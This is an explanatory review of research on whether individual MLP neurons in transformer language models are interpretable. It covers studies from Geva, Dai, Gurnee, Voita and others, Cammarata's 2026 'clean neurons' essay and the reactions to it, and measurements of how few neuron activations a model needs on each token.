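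In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked at the top 30 tokens for each output vector, because the top token alone is a narrow test. They again sampled 10 output vectors per layer, from the Wikipedia model and GPT-2, and asked graduate students to find concepts shared by at least four of the 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

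| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' output vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

The output vectors clearly contain more readable content than random vectors do, but in GPT-2 almost two-thirds of the top tokens fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think this result understates how much is readable, because the lists contain rare words and fragments without context, and each list took a student 8.5 minutes on average. The output of a whole layer was harder to read than that of single neurons. Excluding concepts made up of punctuation and very common words, only 19.7% of the layer's top tokens fitted a concept in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2.

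"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space" describes using neuron interpretations to reduce toxic text from GPT-2. It took less than five minutes to find, by hand, ten neurons whose output vectors promoted words such as "safe" and "thank". Fixing their activations at 3 reduced the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8% on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, but raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. Using ten neurons chosen with an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7%.

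*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories directly with learned features.

### Do neurons store facts?

If MLP layers act as memories, individual facts may have their own neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. They used 27,738 facts, each with several prompts that left the answer blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored every neuron on every prompt.

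1. Set the neuron's activation to zero and raise it to its normal value in 20 small steps.
2. At each step, measure the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to the activation.
3. Average the gradients and multiply by the normal activation.

With infinitely many steps, this score would equal the drop in the correct answer's probability when the neuron is set to zero. The team kept the neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of a fact, to drop those that respond only to the wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because the team adjusted the cutoff until the average for each relation was between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while two facts about different relations shared only 0.09.

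Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The method selects neurons by their influence on the answer, so some effect was to be expected. A better check measured the neurons' average activation on texts from the web. It was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on texts collected for the subject alone.

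The team also tried to change the facts BERT recalled by editing the output vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons the same way.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that knowledge neurons don't store knowledge. They applied the method used to find these neurons to grammar, and found a neuron in BERT (number 1094 of layer 9) associated with plural words. The search used only "this", "that", "these" and "those", but setting the neuron to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which doesn't require a plural noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude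 that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

They also found the effects too small for these neurons to be where the model stores its knowledge. Removing the neurons for agreement between words like "these" and their nouns reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cited tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

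This is a good objection to saying that a fact is located in four neurons, but a weak one to interpreting neurons. The plural neuron is one of the clearest examples from this period, because its effect extended to words that weren't used to find it. Niu and colleagues themselves accept that MLP neurons store patterns that people can interpret. If many neurons contribute to recalling each fact, as Shone and Dunlap later found, we would expect small effects.

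### One neuron for French, three for "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched more systematically for neurons that track properties of text. They tested over 100 properties in seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a property, such as whether a text is in French, from the activations of at most k neurons. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the property. If it needs several neurons, the model may have spread the property over them, or the property may be a combination of simpler properties.

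Some single neurons detected properties of text very well, especially neurons in the middle layers and properties of a whole passage. One neuron in the smallest model was active on French text. Setting it to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on French by 8% and barely affected other languages. A neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages that use the word. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so other neurons may serve part of the same function.

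The team also studied 21 word pairs that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security". Many neurons distinguished a pair almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words, but on ordinary text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

A model can still detect a pair by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security" and 3 on some other phrases, which are different for each neuron. No single neuron identifies "social security", because each responds more strongly to other phrases. But the three activations add up to 6 on "social security" and only about 3 on any other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that behave much like this, and the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the team checked.

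This is evidence for the superposition argument in a real language model. Word pairs suit superposition because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs never interfere with each other. In the triangle example, the model recovers each concept perfectly under this condition. Judging by the weights, the first quarter of the layers seemed to rely on superposition much more than the rest. But even for word pairs, single neurons were better detectors than random directions in the same layer, so the neuron basis still mattered.

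The study also showed how easy it is to mislabel a neuron. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on the test data. On a fuller count, titles made up less than half of its activations and the rest were section headings, so the label was only too narrow. The label for one of the word-pair neurons was less accurate. When the team searched 10 billion tokens for that neuron's strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", which nobody would have guessed from the smaller sample.

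Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that even the French neuron is monosemantic, because a search can always miss a rare second meaning. They knew of no work that had rigorously shown this for any neuron in a transformer language model. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which may or may not be part of the same concept, depending on how "French" is defined.

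### Token detectors, positions and dead neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) avoided part of this problem by counting all of a neuron's activations, not just the strongest. They studied OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so it is always clear whether a neuron has fired. A neuron counted as a token detector if it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of one to five tokens and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

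In the largest model, 5,351 neurons met this strict definition, about 0.2% of its more than two million neurons. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

The weather neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them. Voita and colleagues explain this by what the residual stream has to do. It starts out representing the current token and must end up representing the next one, so the model has to get rid of the current token at some point. The earlier study of output vectors had emphasised promotion. (The token detectors are far too few to contradict the strengthening that Gerstner and Schütze found in early layers.)

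Other neurons responded to a token's position, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fired on certain ranges of positions, and together they covered the whole input. Such neurons are easy to interpret but don't fit the key-value account, because their keys match no pattern in the text and their values don't seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens.

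Many neurons in the larger models were "dead", meaning they never fired on a varied sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Nearly all dead neurons were in the first half of the model, where the token detectors are. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers process a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to individual patterns, while later layers process too many concepts for this.

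That is hard to reconcile with the results for Pythia, where the early layers seemed the most mixed. The two studies may have looked at different things, since there are far more word pairs than single words. The models also differed in size, with the largest OPT model almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model tested. But the dead neurons are still a problem for the simplest version of the superposition argument, because a layer that is short of neurons would be expected to use most of them. Some of the dead neurons may be highly specialised, responding only to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens.

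Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter version had no dead neurons, and its neurons did not specialise in a few tokens. It applies LayerNorm after each block, while the others apply it before. Seemingly minor design choices may therefore affect whether a model has interpretable neurons.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Most of these studies began with a property and looked for neurons that matched it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues instead looked for neurons that behaved the same way across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, so they didn't have to guess what a neuron does. They reasoned that a neuron that appears in every model probably represents something real and is more likely to be monosemantic.

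They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they averaged its highest correlations in each of the other four models. They then subtracted the average they got after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of those models, which shows how well neurons would match if the neuron basis didn't matter. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5.

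In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was similar in a Pythia model and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. The universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally fired strongly, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. For the other neurons, the inputs to the nonlinearity mostly followed a bell curve, with no sharp split between inactivity and strong firing.

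The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, and many belonged to families. Some responded to a particular letter and to words starting with it, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical text. Recurring patterns in the weights showed that many neurons in late layers promoted or suppressed a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. The suppressing neurons usually came in later layers than the promoting ones. Other neurons switched off an attention head (one unit of an attention block) by making it attend to the first token.

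*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons in five GPT-2 models through training. These neurons appeared early and became more common, and over 80% of them were still universal at the next stage. Ablating them significantly raised the model's loss and changed its predictions.

The other 98.7% of neurons may still be interpretable, because two models could learn the same concepts but divide them up differently. If one model had a single neuron for sport and the other had separate neurons for football, tennis and hockey, none of the four might correlate strongly enough with a neuron in the other model to pass, although a person could understand all of them. The result does show that most neurons don't recur in every training run, so an interpretation of one model's neurons will mostly not carry over to another model.

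### Neurons that adjust confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also found a few neurons that change how confident the model is without favouring any particular token. These neurons act through the LayerNorm just before the unembedding. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, it has no direct effect on any token's score. But it lengthens the residual stream vector, so the LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it, and all the scores move closer together.

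*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) is about neurons that control a model's confidence in its predictions. For example, if three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 87%. If a neuron halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 67%.

A neuron whose output vector barely affects any token directly would probably fail the usual tests. The list of tokens that the vector promotes would look meaningless because of this weak effect, and the text that activates the neuron most strongly might have nothing in common except that the next word is hard to predict. So a neuron that looks uninterpretable may do something that researchers haven't thought to test for.

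### Why these results didn't settle the question

By the end of 2024, researchers had found neurons that detect words, topics and languages, neurons that promote or suppress sets of tokens, neurons that deal with grammar, position or confidence, and neurons involved in arithmetic. They had also published catalogues of machine-written neuron descriptions. Together, this work was strong evidence that some neurons are interpretable.

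Most of these studies reported only the neurons that passed a search. With thousands of neurons and a hundred properties to try, some good matches are likely even if most neurons have no clear interpretation. Where the studies give the share of neurons that matched, it is small, at about 0.2% for token detectors and 1–4% for universal neurons. The remaining neurons may still be interpretable, since each search could find only the kind of neuron it was designed for.

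The two studies by Geva and colleagues are the exception because they used random samples of neurons, and they are the best evidence from this period that interpretable neurons are common. However, Geva and colleagues examined only the strongest activations in one study and only the top tokens in the other, and in neither did they test whether their descriptions predicted when a neuron would fire on new text. Bricken and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which the typical neuron scored poorly, but their model was very small. Nobody had yet run a comparably strict test on a random sample of neurons from a large model with gated MLPs, treating each pole separately.

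## The case that most neurons are already interpretable

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He had co-written *Zoom In*, so he was partly arguing against his own work. In his view, he and others had misread the famous polysemantic examples, the network that contained them was badly designed, and the tools for looking at neurons were poor. He writes that with better tools and newer models, people can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this claim a working hypothesis and describes the essay as informal.

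A neuron is "clean" if the things it responds to belong together, even if there are several of them. A person can study clean neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate the things each one responds to.

### Two explanations for mixed neurons

Cammarata compares two accounts of polysemanticity, which differ on why a single neuron can respond to several things.

On the first account, which is how he describes superposition, the packing is arbitrary. A network groups related things together until it runs out of neurons, then puts unrelated things together because they don't interfere with one another. Many different groupings would work about equally well, so researchers learn almost nothing from the one the network ends up with. They would have to undo the packing, which is the purpose of an SAE, before they could study anything.

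Cammarata's own account is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern, spreads to related patterns during training, and then spreads from those to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it began to fire on "diy" as well, and later on the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. The spelling and the phrase are linked through "diy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron would find nothing in common between them.

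The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), which Cammarata co-wrote before he had watched neurons grow during training. He has since watched them and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

The two accounts differ on whether knowing some of a neuron's functions helps a researcher find the others. If a researcher has found four of a neuron's five functions, those four are no help in guessing the fifth under arbitrary packing. But if the neuron developed each function by extending an earlier one, the fifth should be similar to one of the four, so the researcher knows where to look.

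### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article in the Chinese technology press, describes how his team reached this conclusion. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that the procedure that generated the images in *Zoom In* could add whiskers and fur even if the neuron didn't need them. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the way real images activate the neuron, and looked for images that lower the neuron's value. Fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered its value.

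The flames and the fireboat are the best evidence because they share little with cats and cars except shape. The new reading must also explain the cat legs that activated the neuron in *Zoom In*. The round objects help show what the neuron computes, but detecting them isn't a second function. InceptionV1's ReLU removes negative values, so later layers can't tell a wheel from anything else that fails to activate the neuron.

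The other example is the circuit in which a car detector feeds several dog neurons, supposedly so that later layers could recover "car" from the combination. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, his team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect camera-facing objects with two symmetrical sides, such as dogs' faces and the fronts of cars. The output of these neurons then goes to the circuits for cars and for dogs.

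If this is right, the network still recognises cars from a combination of neurons, but each neuron in the combination means something by itself. Cammarata adds that he has seen only one circuit of this kind and knows of no other published one. The nearest case in a language model is probably the "social security" example from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where three neurons together identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. That example shows that the information is present in the three activations, but not whether later layers use it.

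### Retraining InceptionV1

Researchers once thought that people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, Leiphone reports. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow". He retrained the network with newer techniques that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

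Because the size of the network and the data didn't change, this is good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the only reason the old layer was hard to interpret. It also fits Voita and colleagues' finding that the one OPT model with LayerNorm in a different place had no neurons specialised in a few tokens. Cammarata reports that even in the original architecture, the least readable neurons he could find had come to respond to neighbouring features rather than random ones.

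Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have been the most mixed. A small version has one neuron that covers many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars.

Leiphone describes a harsher test on a single layer, 3b. Cammarata cut it from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so all the information had to pass through those ten neurons. He could interpret all ten. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two responded to round shapes.

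The result counts against the idea that a network packs concepts into neurons arbitrarily whenever it has too few neurons to give each concept its own. It is weaker evidence against the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which overlap helps only when concepts are rare. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so the theory may not predict overlap for them, although a curve at a particular angle and position is less common.

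Looking at the ten neurons one at a time also can't show how much they represent together. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for curves that open upwards and 0.5 for curves that open sideways, and a second neuron has the reverse. A person would correctly label both "curves", but a later layer could compute the angle by comparing the two activations. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

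Leiphone also reports that SAE features responded to a several times broader range of inputs than the original neurons did, and suggests that many SAE features may be artefacts of the method. One comparison in an image network is far too little evidence for that suggestion.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The essay's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a gated model. Cammarata and his colleagues treated each pole separately in the audit.

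| Estimated share of poles | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, including very large ones such as Kimi K3. For contrast, he cites an OpenAI project he started, which published its results in 2023 and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

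The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The older project tested how well explanations predicted the activations of whole neurons in GPT-2, while the audit assessed how many jobs a pole has. The model, tools, unit and question all changed, so the two figures don't show how much of the difference comes from newer models having cleaner neurons.

Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how deep in the network a neuron is, what one counts as a single thing, and above all how weak an activation one includes. A Trump neuron's strongest activations are about Trump, while its weaker ones include MAGA hats and people connected with him. A Titanic neuron's weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. In Cammarata's experience, weak activations mostly add related things and rarely make a readable neuron unreadable. In some smaller samples that he studied more closely,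 about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

Researchers can define a "strong" activation in different ways. Suppose a neuron's largest activation is 10 and 1% of its activations are above 2. A researcher who keeps the top 1% will read everything above 2, while one who keeps only activations above half the maximum will start at 5 and may see the neuron respond much more consistently. Cammarata doubts that one rule suits all neurons. He included an overall figure only because early readers felt lost without one, and he asks people to treat it as a rough indication.

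The share that nobody understands is small, but models have a lot of neurons. Gemma 3 4B has 696,320 poles, so 2–4% of them would be roughly 14,000 to 28,000.

### Who decides what is related?

The audit and the theory both depend on judgments that one thing is related to another. Cammarata and his colleagues made those judgments, and finding that things were related would support their hypothesis. That doesn't make them wrong, but people are very good at finding links after the fact. To illustrate recursive generalization, Leiphone describes a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. The links are colour, shape and location. If any kind of link is allowed at any step, someone could probably connect almost any two things.

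A blinded control would help. Researchers could show judges real sets of texts that all activate one pole, along with fake sets mixed from several poles. The judges would say whether the texts in each set are related, without knowing which sets are real. If they said yes to the fake sets nearly as often, the 90% figure would mean little. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, published in November 2026, does compare neurons with random directions.

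Recursive generalization also makes predictions that depend less on anyone's sense of what is related:

- A neuron should reach distant things through intermediate ones. Copies of the model saved during training should show the "iy" neuron responding to "diy" before "do it yourself". A neuron that picked up two distant jobs with nothing in between would count against the account.
- Things that share a neuron should tend to turn up in the same documents, as "diy" and "do it yourself" do. Arbitrary packing should favour things that rarely occur together, because they interfere least.
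- If someone trains the model again from a different random start, the new groupings may differ, but things that share a neuron should again be closer to each other than random pairs are.

The neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* that responded to both HTTP requests and Korean text, among other things, looks like a counterexample. To explain it by recursive generalization, someone would have to show how it generalized from one to the other. The model was very small, so failing to find such an explanation might not be much evidence about current models, but it would show that arbitrary packing does happen in some language models.

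### From photographs to text

The vision experiments are the most thorough part of Cammarata's case, but it isn't obvious that they carry over to language. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about a thousand classes, while a language model has to deal with dozens of languages, programming code and obscure people. The superposition argument depends on there being many rare concepts, which is much more plausible for text than for a thousand kinds of object. Shrinking an image network leaves it with fewer neurons without making the concepts rare.

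So the claim about language models needs evidence from language models. The audit provides some, and Shone and Dunlap later found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A theoretical argument also reaches a similar conclusion, without recursive generalization. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, even in models close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that overlap in both places would create too much interference, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Linsefors also cites evidence from a method that splits a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there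 were neurons, but one would expect more if the layers contained more mechanisms than neurons.

This claim is limited to MLP neurons and does not imply that whole neural networks are already interpretable. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, seems to hold a similar view. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream and for attention.

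### How people responded

The 26,000-word essay got a lot of attention. Leiphone reports that the OpenAI researcher known as roon called it an important moment in the history of science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

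Newsroom America relays the reactions of three researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

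Potts's first point was fair when the essay came out, since the detailed tests appeared only later, in the companion paper. Hilton's figure and the audit can both be roughly right, though they seem to conflict, because they measure different things. A person could have a good label for 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain how those neurons work together to produce a particular answer. Cammarata has conceded part of this, saying that some people had taken his claims too far and that the good news has limits and is not a full solution.

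Another objection is that neurons that are easy to read on the ordinary text researchers test on may be harder to read in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work and thinks at least some of it will transfer to other transformers. But researchers originally studied models' internals partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before, including in unfamiliar situations. Recursive generalization strengthens this objection, because a neuron's least obvious offshoots may be the ones that ordinary text rarely activates.

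Researchers had also begun returning to neurons before Cammarata's essay. Transluce released neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in October 2024, two years earlier, and Choi and colleagues were already using them to search for neurons and steer the model in plain language. Transluce researchers later traced circuits through individual neurons. Cammarata mainly added an explanation of why neurons had looked so mixed and a much stronger claim about how many of them are readable.

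inneratom-ai's objection is about the number of neurons involved, and it would apply even if every neuron were readable. Larger models need more neurons on each token, although these make up a smaller share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

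## How few neurons a model needs on each token

Most of the evidence that neurons are interpretable concerns their strong activations. But on any one token, most of a layer's neurons have small but nonzero activations, and the layer adds the contributions of all of them to the residual stream. If the small activations matter, someone who understands only the strong ones is missing part of the computation. Superposition would also be easiest to overlook in weak activations, since that is mainly where a neuron's extra concepts showed up in the toy models.

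### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its layers, a small network called the router picks a few of many MLP blocks, or experts, for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons between them. The test had three steps:

1. In every layer and on every token, keep the 320 activations that are furthest from zero.
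2. Set the other 3,776 to zero.
3. Measure how much the model's loss rises.

The loss rose by only 2.9%, although 92.2% of these activations were gone. This doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because different neurons make the top 320 on different tokens. (Shabalin and Piotrowski used layers pruned in a similar way as a rival to transcoders.)

Tigges and colleagues also looked at single neurons across many tokens. They found that most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which together make up about 6% of its activations. They add that the model depends more on stronger activations, which they can also describe more precisely.

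Fewer neurons might be enough with a better ranking. Sorting by activation ignores the length of the output vector, so it would keep a neuron with an activation of 3 and an output vector of length 1 over one with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 5, even though the second neuron adds more to the residual stream.

However, the 92.2% figure leaves out each layer's shared expert, which processes every token and which the test left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. (This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,608.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same 2.9% rise. The 12% figure is the fairer one to compare with other models.

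### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

The original test covered one model, but inneratom-ai repeated it on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This time, inneratom-ai fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, or about 1.33 million in total.

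| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

The last column, calculated from the sizes in the models' names, shows that the families differ less than their overall rises suggest. The Gemma models span a hundredfold range of sizes, and the Granite models only a fourfold range. Models of similar size still differ across families. For example, Granite 8B needs about 60% more neurons than OLMo 7B.

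Part of the rise may come from how inneratom-ai set the limit, which allows the loss to increase by 2.9%. Larger models start with a lower loss, so the limit is stricter for them. It allows an increase of 0.10 for a model with a loss of 3.5, but only 0.06 for a model with a loss of 2.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier study, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, using a different standard. They measured the largest share of activations they could remove while a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy on nine tasks. They kept the largest activations, however many it took for their absolute values to add up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total, so the method keeps more neurons where the activity is more evenly spread. If the fraction is 80%, for example, it keeps two activations out of 5, 3, 1, 0.5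 and 0.5, but four out of five equal ones.

Multiplying their shares by the number of neurons in each model gives a rough count of the neurons left on each token:

| Model | Share removed | Neurons left per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 345,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 73,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 221,000 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 62,000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 188,000 |
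| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 608,000 |

So the rising count isn't just a result of measuring loss. But size isn't the only factor, since Qwen2.5 32B tolerated less pruning than Qwen2.5 14B. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also changed the share of neurons that could be removed. That share rose from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and increased in all three Llama models, but it fell in four of the six Qwen2.5 models.

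These results support the claim that a model relies on a minority of its neurons on each token, and they support it more strongly for larger models. But Gemma 3 27B needs about 4,600 neurons per layer to predict a single token, too many for anyone to read through by hand, even with a perfect label for each. A researcher who wants to explain one behaviour may need far fewer, because these counts are for predicting text of all kinds. Neither study tested a model with more than 35 billion parameters, so the results don't show how many neurons the trillion-parameter models in Cammarata's essay would need.

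### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router leaves most neurons unused on each token, even before any pruning. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. Szatkowski and colleagues found that its experts tolerate about as much further pruning as dense models do, and that some individual experts tolerate much more. The larger mixture-of-experts Granite model again needed more neurons than the smaller one, mostly because it has more layers.

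*Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, and their neurons do look unusually selective: each neuron's strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. But inneratom-ai found that this holds only on the tokens that the router sends to them. If an expert receives mostly computer code, its neurons have little chance to fire on poetry, even if they would respond to it. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens.

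This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on that model. Until someone does, a result from its experts is weak evidence about dense models, even though Cammarata reports that the two kinds look similar.

### How much is a 2.9% rise in loss?

A 2.9% rise in loss can matter, because small differences in loss can separate very different models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should use loss to compare their models. Pachocki reports losses on a fixed set of text of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Raising GPT-4's loss by 2.9% would add 0.026, which is about a third of the gap between the two models.

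Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The 0.026 rise in loss is therefore equal to a little over a year of progress at the old pace, or two months at the new one. These comparisons are rough, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and Tigges and colleagues tested a different model on different text.

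Another approach is to estimate how much less training would have produced the same loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, did this for SAEs. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate depends heavily on how fast loss falls with more training, which is hard to estimate, as Neel Nanda pointed out in reply. A 2.9% rise in loss would cancel about one doubling of computation if each doubling lowered the loss by 3%. If each doubling lowered it by only 1%, the same rise would cancel almost three doublings, making the model about as good as one trained with a seventh of the computation.

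All of these conversions assume that pruning makes a model slightly worse at everything, as less training would. But severe damage on a few tokens can produce the same average increase in loss. Suppose the loss rises by 0.058. If it rises equally on every token, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%, which hardly matters. If the whole increase comes from one token in a hundred, each of those correct tokens becomes about 330 times less likely. The model could still write fluent text, but one wrong token can ruin a long calculation.

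### Reasoning and double-negative activations

There is some evidence that removing activations harms reasoning more than average loss suggests. *Sirius* (2024), a paper on efficient inference, tested two pruning methods that removed half of the activations. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped significantly in every model tested, and coding performance also fell. One method picked neurons by their gate values, and the other fixed its choice after reading the prompt. Both are cruder than ranking the activations on each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove 52% of activations when they ranked by activation but only 28% when they ranked by gate value, so half was probably too much for a method based on gates.

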